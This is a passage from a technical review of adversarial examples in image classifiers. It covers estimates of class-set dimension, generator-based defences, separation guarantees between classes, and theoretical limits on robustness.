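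(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of 10.

The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its closest and second-closest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in 20, so ratios very close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The estimate is too low when there are too few samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound for the networks.

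| Classifier | Pixel values | Participation ratio of a class | Nearest-neighbour estimate | Same two estimates for natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 and 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 | about 10 and 24 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 and 21 |
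| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 and 45 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 (participation ratio only) |

CLIP has no fixed classes. It scores how well an image matches a text, so Salvatore and colleagues defined the set for each prompt as all images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to it. Ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 against short prompts, and noise about 0.25. The set for a gibberish prompt, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", had the same dimension as the sets for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", so the dimension estimate in CLIP has little to do with the prompt's meaning.

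Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy correlated with lower dimension, and ImageNet networks showed the same trend. One of the most robust networks (71% robust accuracy) produced recognisable pictures of a horse, a dog and a deer from noise. Its participation ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80. Nearly all the other samples look like noise to a person.

The relationship is loose, though. Another network has a robust accuracy of 43%, but its participation ratio for frogs is 3,016, barely below that of a network with no robustness.

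Salvatore and colleagues explain the connection with a model in which the class is a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The 6 appears because two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square. In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, nothing can reduce this difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the random image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that distance.

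In the paper's simulation, the radii range evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. For d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. The second is zero, because √(20/6) is only 1.8. The ellipsoid is then almost as far away as another random image, whose expected squared distance is 512.

For d = 3,060, the first term falls to 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, for a total of 13. This total is too small because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. The true squared distance to a full-dimensional ellipsoid with these radii is about 50, which matches the paper's figure.

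A squared distance of 50 is far below 509, but it is still a distance of about 7, and the usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 allows a distance of at most 1.74. The model therefore reproduces the trend, but the class remains too far away for an ordinary attack to reach.

### What the dimension estimates measure

The same formula shows that dimension does not measure volume. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of only 0.1 in each has an expected squared distance of about 507 from a random image, nearly the same as the 20-dimensional one. Conversely, a tangle of thin threads could pass close to every image yet fill almost none of the space. Salvatore and colleagues infer from the dimensions that there are exponentially many images that the network classifies as cats but people do not. They may well be right, but the inference requires a measurement of volume, which they did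 not make.

The estimates also depend heavily on where the search starts. An informal blog critique of the paper repeated the sampling but started from single-colour images instead of noise, and obtained a participation ratio of about 3 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. Its writer does not believe these figures either, and presents them as evidence that the method is unreliable.

The results seem to differ so much because the estimate in both versions describes the starting images, which the search barely changed. A plain coloured image has three free numbers, its red, green and blue values, so a collection of such images has a participation ratio of at most 3 before any search begins. For N images of pure noise, the expected participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With a million images, that is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly the figures for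 the standard networks.

Even so, the search can stop so early only because a standard network has confident "cat" images very close to almost any noise image. Salvatore and colleagues measured these distances directly, and for the networks with the highest dimensions the squared distance falls towards zero. They also started searches from natural images of other classes, and the distances were slightly shorter than from noise. The objection does not affect this finding about distance, which does not depend on an estimate of dimension.

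The correlation with robustness is harder to interpret. For the most robust networks, the search must move a squared distance of about 600, more than the 512 that separates two random images. Moving that far can erase most of the variety in the starting noise, which alone would lower the estimated dimension. The paper presents low dimension and large distance as two confirmed predictions, but they may largely measure the same thing.

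The 90% threshold adds to the problem because the set measured for a robust network probably leaves out most of the natural images that the network classifies correctly. Robust networks usually give those images only 60% to 70% confidence, while a standard network often gives natural images more than 95%.

Two of the same researchers had earlier measured the dimension differently. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a random flat slice of pixel space through a training image and searched it for an image that the network would confidently assign to a chosen class. Two flat sets in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. So if the search needs slices of at least d\* dimensions to succeed, the class has an effective dimension of about D − d\*.

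For a standard CIFAR-10 network, every class had an estimated dimension above 3,000. The choice of starting images made no difference, so the high dimension is not just a product of starting from noise. However, the slices extend without limit, so this method shows that a class can be reached in most slices of modest dimension, but not that it is nearby.

Fort and colleagues also found the opposite correlation. Networks that were more accurate and more resistant to corrupted images had classes of higher dimension. Resistance to blur or noise is different from resistance to an attacker, so the two papers don't strictly contradict each other. But the 2022 result makes it hard to accept that a lower dimension is always better, or that robustness requires networks to reach the 10 or 20 dimensions of natural images.

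Those 10 or 20 dimensions are a poor measure of human perception. They describe the photographs in a dataset, whereas the network's set includes every image it would accept. People still see a cat when a little noise is added to every pixel of a cat picture, and that noise can vary in all 3,072 directions, so the set of images that people accept as cats also has full dimension. In the blog critique, both estimators gave about 250 for noisy images that people would still recognise, which happens to match the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

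Kamberov (2025) goes further in *Doppelgangers and Adversarial Vulnerability* and argues that the structure that perception gives to a space of inputs "rarely aligns with a manifold topology". In that case, no single number of dimensions would describe that structure.

People do differ from standard networks, since they don't mistake the noise samples for cats. The paper also found that even the robust networks' main directions of variation match those of natural images barely better than chance. But the evidence doesn't support comparing 3,060 dimensions with 20 to measure how much people differ from standard networks.

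Salvatore and colleagues' samples from noise show that a network's scores are unreliable far from any photograph. The off-manifold conjecture concerns images within 8/255 of a photograph, which are a tiny part of the sampled space. The results also don't rule out fooling images that stay on the manifold.

### Detecting attacks by their dimension

If attacks push images off a low-dimensional set, estimating local dimension might reveal which images were attacked. In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) credit Ma and colleagues with an earlier detector of this kind. It relied on the finding that an attacked image has a higher-dimensional neighbourhood in a network's hidden layers than a clean image does.

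GradID instead uses each image's gradient, which measures how the classifier's error would change with each weight in the last layer. It adds this gradient to a reference collection from clean images and re-estimates the collection's dimension. GradID flags the image as an attack if the new estimate falls outside the 10th to 90th percentile range for clean images. Here the attacked images have the lower dimension. Razmjoo and colleagues suggest that an attacked image sits in a narrow, steep part of the error surface, which forces its gradients into fewer directions.

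On CIFAR-10, GradID caught between 92.7% and 100% of attacked images, depending on the attack. On COCO, a dataset of larger photographs, it caught between 85.4% and 95.3%. But these rates count only attacked images, and the percentile rule by design also flags about one clean image in five. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused mainly on attacks not designed to evade the detector.

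A more basic problem is that GradID may be detecting the classifier's mistakes rather than anything about the geometry of the attack. The gradient depends on a label as well as an image, and in these experiments each attacked image kept its true label, so a successful attack produced a large error by definition. In real use nobody has the true label, and anyone who did could catch the attack by comparing it with the classifier's answer.

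## Why can a low-dimensional generator not produce the fooling image?

A generator that can produce the natural image x can always come within ε of the fooling image x + δ by producing x. It may be unable to reach x + δ itself, and how much closer it can get depends on the direction of δ.

### Splitting a perturbation

Close to x, the range of a smooth generator looks like a flat sheet with k dimensions. Its directions are the ways the image changes when someone nudges each of the k numbers in the code. Any perturbation is the sum of a part along this sheet and a part across it, at right angles, so

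‖δ‖² = ‖δ_along‖² + ‖δ_across‖².

The generator can adjust its code to reproduce the part of the perturbation along its range, but not the part across it, so it gets no closer to the fooling image than about ‖δ_across‖.

A random perturbation spreads its squared length evenly over all D directions, and a share of about k/D falls along the range. Take a CIFAR-10 generator with k = 20, which is close to the 10 and 24 dimensions that *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates for natural images. The longest perturbation within the L-infinity budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74. If its direction is random, the part along the range has a length of about

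1.74 × √(20/3,072) ≈ 0.14,

and the part across it has a length of about 1.73. Replacing the perturbed image with the nearest image in the range would remove more than 99% of the squared length. Even with codes of 128 numbers, the part along the range would be only 0.36 long.

For random noise, this reasoning can be proved. Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks* that a gradient method that searches a generator's range for the closest image reduces the squared length of Gaussian noise to a fraction of order k/D of its original value. *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (2026) finds the same scaling for autoencoders trained to remove noise. Its error bound also has a term for noise strong enough to make projection onto a curved manifold fail, but below a certain noise level this term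 shrinks exponentially as D grows.

An attacker's perturbation against an ordinary classifier follows the gradient rather than a random direction, and Melamed and colleagues showed that this gradient can be large perpendicular to the data. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* measured the effect on FONTS, a synthetic dataset of letters whose generator is known exactly. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles, and their distance from it was about equal to the length of the perturbation, so projection would remove nearly all of such an attack.

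But an attacker who knows about the generator has no reason to attack in those directions. The attacker can put all 1.74 of the perturbation along the generator's range, about twelve times as much as in the random case. The generator can reproduce that change almost exactly, so the split gives no protection in the worst case. Whether such an attack succeeds depends on how far apart the classes are.

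### A guarantee from the distance between classes

Suppose each class has its own generator, and every image in one class's range is at least 2r away from every image in any other's. A classifier that labels each input with the class whose range is nearest will then correctly label any image from these ranges after a perturbation shorter than r.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Let x be an image in the frog range, and let ‖δ‖ < r. The frog range contains x, so it is at most ‖δ‖ away from x + δ. For any image u in another range,

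2r ≤ ‖x − u‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + ‖x + δ − u‖,

which gives ‖x + δ − u‖ ≥ 2r − ‖δ‖ > r. The frog range is therefore nearer than any other.

The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chose δ, so full knowledge of the defence doesn't help the attacker. If the two closest images from different ranges are exactly 2r apart, no classifier can guarantee a radius larger than r for every image in the ranges, because the midpoint between those two images is r from both and can have only one label.

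The argument works for any norm, but the classifier has to measure distance in the norm that limits the attacker. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the best boundaries for L2 and L-infinity can differ greatly. For two concentric spheres, the best L-infinity boundary comes within an L2 distance of order 1/√D of the inner sphere. A system that inverts its generators in L2 needs an L2 radius of at least 1.74 to cover every attack within the usual L-infinity budget.

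*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves the same guarantee for classes defined directly as sets of images, and measures how far apart the classes are in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value. That would give r = 0.106, more than three times the budget of 0.031. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220. In SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance between training images of different classes is 0.094, once three bad examples out of 73,257 are removed.

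These distances are between individual photographs. Ranges that contain the photographs also contain many other images, so the ranges can be closer together than the photographs but not farther apart. The measurements therefore give an upper bound on the separation between the ranges, but the guarantee requires a lower bound.

A single continuous generator for all classes can't satisfy the condition. As the code moves gradually from a frog's to a truck's, the image changes continuously, so at some point the label has to change between two almost identical images. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* proves a related result. If the codes come from a mixture of fewer Gaussians than the data have separate pieces, a continuous generator must also produce images that are unlikely under the data distribution.

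Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a version that still works with one generator. Their classifier is Invert and Classify without the rejection step: it returns the label that an existing classifier f gives to the projection G(z\*). If x is a generated image, G(z\*) is at least as close to x + δ as x is, so

‖x − G(z\*)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + ‖x + δ − G(z\*)‖ ≤ 2‖δ‖.

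The attacker can therefore move the projected image by at most twice the length of the perturbation. If f gives the same label to every generated image within distance s of x, the new classifier still gives x that label after any perturbation shorter than s/2.

Fawzi and colleagues also measured how much projection could help on CIFAR-10, using a GAN with codes of 100 numbers. For a quarter of the generated images, an ordinary network changed its label after a perturbation of no more than 0.020% of the typical image length. When the perturbed image had to stay in the range, this figure rose to 0.59%. Projection would therefore raise the tolerance from 0.020% to at least half of that, 0.295%, which is about fifteen times as much. This is still small. For an image with a length of 28 (3,072 values of 0.5), it is a change of about 0.08, compared with the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The tolerance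 is still limited by how robust f is to changes within the range.

### What errors in the generator and the search cost

The guarantee assumes that the frog range contains the clean image exactly and that the search finds the nearest image in each range. Suppose instead that the nearest image in the frog range is η away from the clean image, and that the search may return a distance up to τ larger than the true minimum. The distances that the system compares then satisfy

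frog: at most ‖δ‖ + η + τ,

any other class: at least 2r − ‖δ‖ − η.

The label is certain to be correct if the first number is smaller than the second, which means

‖δ‖ < r − η − τ/2.

The misfit η counts fully because it can move the input both away from its own range and towards another, while the search error τ counts half because it does harm only when searching the input's own range. If the input is a frog, a poor search of the truck range overestimates the distance to that range, which cannot cause the frog to be misclassified.

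For example, suppose the ranges are at least 6 apart in L2, so r = 3, and that η = 0.8 and τ = 0.6. The safe radius is then 3 − 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.9. Under an attack of length 1.74, the system finds a frog at most 3.14 away, while every other class is at least 3.46 away. If η rises to 1.2, the safe radius falls to 1.5, and the guarantee no longer covers this attack because the system could find a frog 3.54 away and a truck only 3.06 away.

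An η of 0.8 requires a very accurate generator, because it corresponds to a typical error of less than four brightness steps per pixel value. An error of ten steps everywhere would give an η of 2.2. A linear generator could use the 216 directions that account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If pixel values typically differ from their average by 0.25, the missing 5% amounts to an L2 distance of about 3.1, more than the whole radius in the example. A nonlinear generator can fit the images better with the same number of codes, but 20 codes is far fewer than 216.

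However, the formula describes a worst case. Suppose the generators all miss some fine texture that is perpendicular to everything they can vary. In L2, this texture adds the same amount to the squared distance from each range, so the order of the distances doesn't change. The misfit is harmful only to the extent that it brings the image closer to a wrong class.

*Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (Bora, Jalal and colleagues, 2017) separates the same two errors in a related problem, reconstructing an image from a few measurements. Its bound on the reconstruction error is six times the misfit of the generator, plus three times the measurement noise, plus twice the shortfall of the search. The shortfall seemed to go to zero in the paper's experiments, but these included no attacker, and an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes the search fail. *Learning the Projection onto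 the Data Support* (2026) proposes training a model to compute the nearest point on the manifold directly. This would replace the search with a learned map, which has its own errors.

If r is known, a system can also check its answer. If δ is shorter than r − η, no wrong class has an image within r of the input. Any generated image within r therefore has the correct label, even if the search missed a closer one. If the search finds no such image, the system can decline to answer.

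### A short code does not keep the range small

The proof does not use k, the length of the generator's code. Even a generator with a very short code can have a range that passes close to almost every image, if that range is crumpled enough.

Bailey and Telgarsky (2018), in *Size-Noise Tradeoffs in Generative Networks*, construct generators of this kind. The simplest turns a single number into a point in a square. As the number goes from 0 to 1, the point zigzags so often that it comes near every part of the square. Their bound implies that a network with 24 units in two layers can produce a curve whose average distance from a random point in a square of side 1 is at most 0.014.

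The construction also works at the size of CIFAR-10. With k = 20, D = 3,072 and a network of 153 layers with about 3,700 units each, the bound implies that random points in the pixel cube, the set of all images with values between 0 and 1, are within 1.73 of the range on average. *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models* (2019) gives another example, a generator with a small, fixed number of layers whose range contains every vector with only a few nonzero entries, such as a perturbation that changes only a few pixels.

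These generators have to be extremely steep, and a covering count shows how steep. A generator has steepness L if moving the code by some distance never moves the image by more than L times that distance. The covering number of a set, as *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Compressive Sensing with Generative Models* (2019) defines it, is the smallest number of points needed for every member of the set to be within a given distance of one of them. If all codes lie within a radius B of the origin, the argument of Bora and colleagues gives at most

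(4LB/s)^k

generated images such that everything in the range is within s of one of them.

Now suppose the range came within 1.74 of every point in the pixel cube, and take s = 1.74. Balls of radius 3.48 around the selected images would then cover the whole cube. The cube has a volume of 1, but a ball of radius 3.48 in 3,072 dimensions has a volume of only about 10^−1,802. Covering the cube would take at least 10^1,802 balls, so

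(4LB/1.74)^20 ≥ 10^1,802,

and LB, the steepness times the code radius, would have to be at least about 10^90. A smaller value of s raises this minimum to about 10^133.

Codes drawn from the usual Gaussian distribution are about √k long, or 4.5 here. Even with a steepness of 200 and codes up to 5 long, LB is only 1,000, and less than 10^−1,734 of the cube lies within 1.74 of the range. Unless a generator is extremely steep, it therefore misses nearly all of the cube.

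This result concerns typical points of the cube, which look like static, so it does not show that the truck range stays away from photographs of frogs. All photographs lie in a tiny part of the cube, and the ranges of two generators can come close together there without either generator being steep. A truck generator whose codes allow slightly too many shapes and colours might produce a blurry green object within 1.74 of a frog. Only measuring the distance between the ranges could rule this out.

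### The protection comes from the rule

The nearest-range classifier also maps many dimensions to few, turning 3,072 pixel values into ten distances and then one label. So Alirezaei and Tasdizen's contrast between the two directions of mapping can't explain the guarantee.

The classifier is robust because moving the input by ‖δ‖ changes its distance to each range by at most ‖δ‖. When the classes are 2r apart, the correct class starts with a lead of at least 2r, and the attacker can reduce that lead by at most 2‖δ‖. A feed-forward network that computed the same ten distances would be just as robust. Yang and colleagues built proof-of-concept neural networks with both high accuracy and high robustness on some of their datasets.

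Training such a network to work on new images is harder. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods left large gaps between training and test accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to making robust classifiers generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data. A generator could help if it learned each class's range well from limited data, but that advantage would come from how it learns, not from the geometry.

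### Concentrated classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must be like for any robust classifier to exist. They scale all images to fit inside a ball of radius 1. Suppose a classifier makes errors under attack on at most a share α of the images. Then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − α of the images must lie in a set of volume at most

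C × e^(−Dε),

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. Images that survive every attack must be at least ε inside this region, and moving its boundary inward by ε multiplies its volume by at most (1 − ε)^D.

If the pixel cube is scaled to fit inside the ball, an L2 distance of 1.74 becomes 0.063. The factor e^(−3,072 × 0.063) is about 10^−84, so the images in that class must occupy a tiny part of their region. However, C can be large, which weakens this requirement. If 95% of the images are dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is very robust, and the theorem requires little concentration.

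Concentration alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. The second theorem of Pal and colleagues therefore also requires the classes to be separated. If each class has a set that contains all but a share α of its images, and at most a share γ of the class's images lie within 2ε of another class's set, then some classifier has an error rate of at most α + γ under attack.

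This extends the separation guarantee to classes with some exceptions. If the sets are the ranges of the generators, α is the share of images that the generators can't produce. The proof uses only the two shares, not the volume of the sets, so the guarantee again comes from the separation. The theorem doesn't give a general method for finding the classifier.

Pal and colleagues construct a robust classifier for images near a collection of flat subspaces. It represents the input as a combination of a few training images plus a small remainder, then takes a majority vote among the labels of the training images that determine the combination. The vote stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the input. This polyhedron can extend much farther in some directions than in others, so the classifier can tolerate larger perturbations in those directions.

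An experiment on MNIST digits scaled to length 1 compared the new classifier with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Attacks of length 0.4 pushed the smoothed classifier's accuracy below chance, while the new classifier still recovered the correct digits. But these attacks had to stay inside the polyhedron, where the new classifier's answer can't change. The experiment shows that the polyhedron contains images that fool randomized smoothing, but not that the new classifier resists every attack of length 0.4.

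### When a short code does help

A theorem in *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) gives low dimension a more direct role. The theorem covers two classes of images of the form x = φ(Wz), where z is a code of k numbers, W is a matrix, and φ is an increasing function applied to each pixel value. The codes in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a different centre. These distributions overlap, so r = 0 and the separation guarantee is empty.

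The theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate on clean images. In this model, it works by inverting the generator. When φ leaves its input unchanged, the classifier finds the code of the image and checks which class centre the code favours. Javanmard and Mehrabi define the boundary risk as the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but an attacker can flip. For an L2 attacker and the same φ, their proof gives a boundary risk of at most

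ε / (√(2π) × σ_min),

where σ_min is the smallest factor by which W stretches any change in the code.

If W stretches all code directions equally and each pixel value has a variance of 1 within a class, σ_min is √(D/k). Each number in the code then affects many pixels, and an attacker has to change all of them to imitate a small change in the code. For D = 3,072 and k = 20, σ_min is about 12.4. If one unit in the model corresponds to a typical pixel variation of 0.25, the boundary risk is at most 6% for an L2 budget of 0.5 and at most 22% for a budget of 1.74.

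Here a short code helps because it makes the image redundant, but it doesn't protect every classifier. Javanmard and Mehrabi also consider a classifier that uses only the sign of the first pixel value. Its boundary risk stays above a fixed positive number however large D/k becomes.

One test of the theory on images fitted a simple generative model to the zeros and sixes in MNIST, with 1, 10 or 100 latent dimensions, and classified images generated by each model. For one generated six per model, the attack needed perturbations with L2 lengths of 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively. The length fell as the number of latent dimensions rose, as predicted, but these lengths probably overstate the robustness. The attack followed the gradient of a separate neural network instead of the Bayes-optimal classifier, and no two images in this pixel cube are more than 28 apart.

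The Bayes-optimal classifier is not always robust, either. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) constructs two Gaussian classes for which an attacker can raise this classifier's error rate to nearly one half. Part of the difference between the classes is spread thinly over many directions, and the optimal classifier uses these directions because they help on clean data. A classifier that first projects the input onto a suitable subspace discards them and stays robust.

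In Javanmard and Mehrabi's model, a classifier can become robust even when the generator is unknown. For a linear classifier and the unchanged φ, the condition for robustness depends on q, the share of the squared weights that is perpendicular to the generator's range. These perpendicular weights matter only under attack, and they tighten the condition by a factor of 1/√(1 − q), which is 10 when q is 99%. Adversarial training removes them because they increase the loss under attack without improving the fit. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that the boundary risk of the adversarially trained classifier also goes to zero as σ_min grows relative to the attack.

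## Can a classifier be fooled by images that a generator can produce?

Unlike the nearest-range rule, purification uses an ordinary classifier, as does any search that uses a classifier's score as its target. Both give the classifier only generated images, which helps only if it classifies those images correctly.

Two kinds of change to a generated image can make a classifier mislabel it. In the first, an attacker changes the image's code, which might shorten the tail of a handwritten 8. A person notices the change and still reads an 8, but the image may have changed by much more than ε. In the second, the attacker finds another generated image that a person can't tell from the original. Only the second kind contradicts step 4, which concerns changes within ε. The first still matters for a search over codes, which doesn't limit the size of the change. Researchers call both kinds on-manifold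 adversarial examples.

### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. Each data point is a list of 500 numbers, drawn at random from one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point came from. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

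Their attack followed the gradient but rescaled the point to its original length after every step, so it stayed on its sphere. The attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, two random points on that sphere are about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart. So this network has adversarial examples that lie exactly on the data manifold.

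A simpler network makes it easier to see how such high accuracy can coexist with errors so close by. After a rotation of the input, it answers "outer" when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1.

To label every point correctly, each coefficient α must lie between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. But a random point spreads its length almost evenly over the 500 directions, so its label depends only on the average of the coefficients. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside that range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. An attacker can find the errors by concentrating a point's length in the directions with bad coefficients. With unlimited training data, the same network learned to label every point correctly.

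Gilmer and colleagues also prove a relation between the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error. On the inner sphere in n dimensions, that distance can be no more than about

t/√n,

where t is the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. For an error rate of 1%, t is 2.33, so the limit in 500 dimensions is 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below two in a million. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any given equator. Even if a classifier gathers all its errors into one cap around a pole, the cap reaches close to most points. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were close to this limit.

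In 20 dimensions, the same 1% error rate would allow an average distance of 0.52. For the first network, the attack found no errors in any of the dimensions tested below 100, although a failed attack doesn't prove that none exist. These results weaken the experiment as evidence against low-dimensional generators, because each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, whereas the estimates for CIFAR-10 photographs were between 10 and 24.

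The limit doesn't explain why networks are fragile on real digits either. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3, so the network was more fragile than its error rate required.

The spheres are also easy to separate. Checking whether a point's length exceeds 1.15 classifies every point on both spheres correctly, and this is exactly the nearest-range rule. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) obtains a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. Copying the label of the nearest training point fails because a random outer point is about 1.64 from a typical inner point but 1.84 from a typical outer one. Projection onto the spheres would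 not correct the original network's errors, since the points it misclassifies are already on them.

### A limit on every classifier

Fawzi and colleagues prove a related limit for generated images. They assume that a single generator produces all classes from codes of k numbers drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution. The simplest version of their result also assumes that the generator's steepness is at most L.

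Take any classifier that gives no single label to more than half of the generated images. The share of images that have a differently labelled generated image within distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2) × e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, this is 83%. The proof uses the Gaussian version of the fact about spheres. Any region that holds half of the codes is within distance 2 of about 98% of all codes, and the generator can stretch that distance by a factor of at most L.

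The length of the code affects the theorem's limits by setting a minimum for L. If pixel values typically differ from their average by 0.25, CIFAR-10 images are typically 13.9 from the average image in L2. A generator with a code of k Gaussian values can spread its images that widely only if L is at least 13.9/√k. The table gives the resulting limits for the smoothest generator possible. Its last column uses a sharper form of the theorem for ten equally common classes, which says that a quarter of the images have a differently labelled neighbour within 0.16L.

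| Code length k | Lowest possible L | Distance that suffices for 83% of images | Distance that suffices for 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.22 |
| 3,072 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

If a generator's code has 3,072 dimensions, no classifier could keep its label constant within the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for more than 17% of the images. With a 20-dimensional code, the same 17% limit applies at a distance about twelve times as long, but a quarter of the smoothest generator's images still have a differently labelled neighbour within the 0.5 budget.

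Real generators are much steeper. For a GAN with 100 codes trained on CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues estimated that the distance for a quarter of the images is at most 10% of the typical image length, or 2.8 for an image of length 28, about 13 times the figure in the table. A steep generator can move from one class to another with a small change in its code, which leaves more room between them for a robust classifier.

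The limit is exact when the generator stretches all distances equally and the boundary between two equally common classes is flat in code space. Classifiers with many separate regions do far worse. If a classifier divides a 100-dimensional code space into a checkerboard of unit cells, moving the code by 0.05 can change the label for over 99% of codes, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the centre.

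The theorem is weaker evidence of vulnerability than it looks, because it covers every possible labelling, including the correct one. The differently labelled neighbour of a frog image may really show a truck. The same paper also proves a result for two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images. If neither has a class that is too common, a change of length 2L can alter both of their answers on at least 83% − 2δ of the images. If the second classifier is a person who agrees with the first on 99% of images, then for at least 81% of them some such change alters the person's answer as well as the network's, so it would not count as an adversarial example.

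Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. They suggest low-dimensional, non-smooth generators, and count a model with a separate generator for each class as non-smooth. Such a model can have the gap between classes that the separation guarantee requires.

Robustness to changes that keep an image within the generator's range is therefore the main quantity to measure. If a classifier tolerates such changes up to size r, projecting its inputs onto the range makes it tolerate any change up to size r/2. Its tolerance for arbitrary changes can't exceed r, because they include the in-range ones. It remains to establish how large r is for real networks, and whether the changes that fool them alter the picture's content.

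### Searching a generator's codes

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* searches for on-manifold mistakes while trying to keep the true label fixed. Its definition requires the original class to remain the most probable one for the altered image. To enforce this, the paper trains one generator per class and counts everything from the "8" generator as an 8. Each generator is the decoder of an autoencoder trained with a GAN-style discriminator, and it takes a ten-number code as input.

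The attack encodes a test image, changes each code number by at most 0.3, and decodes the result. It follows the gradient of the classifier's error for up to 40 steps. The paper applies it to four datasets: the synthetic letters of FONTS, handwritten digits (EMNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and faces labelled male or female (CelebA).

Success rates vary greatly with the dataset and the attack. Plots in Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* show that an attack that changes the code by at most 0.3 in L2 norm succeeds on up to roughly 40% of images for FONTS, 10% for Fashion-MNIST and 3% for EMNIST. Another attack, which penalises large changes instead of capping them, succeeds on about 50% to 70% of images on all three. On CelebA, most of the attacked faces were not very realistic, so success there is better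 evidence about the generator than about the classifier.

The changes that fooled a classifier often altered content, such as the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually larger in pixel space. The learned generators also produced some malformed characters, including an irregular "A", and a classifier that rejects such an image is not clearly wrong.

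The paper's main claim is that on-manifold robustness is essentially ordinary generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images. The evidence is that, in networks trained on 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the success rate of the code attack fell together as training data increased. The relation was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly depended on test error, and against one type of network it was nearly 100% whatever the test error.

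Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also reduced the test error, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, whose images the generators approximated less well. When Stutz and colleagues used one generator for all classes, the attack often crossed a true class boundary, and training on the resulting images slightly reduced accuracy.

The claim is right in the sense that an on-manifold error could in principle turn up in a test set. But a test set measures how common errors are, not how close they are to a given image, which is what an attack measures. On the 500-dimensional spheres, errors were too rare to appear in 20 million samples, yet every starting point had one nearby. The two measures are much more closely related when codes have only ten numbers, so the claim is more plausible for low-dimensional generators than as a general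 law.

### Curves with known labels

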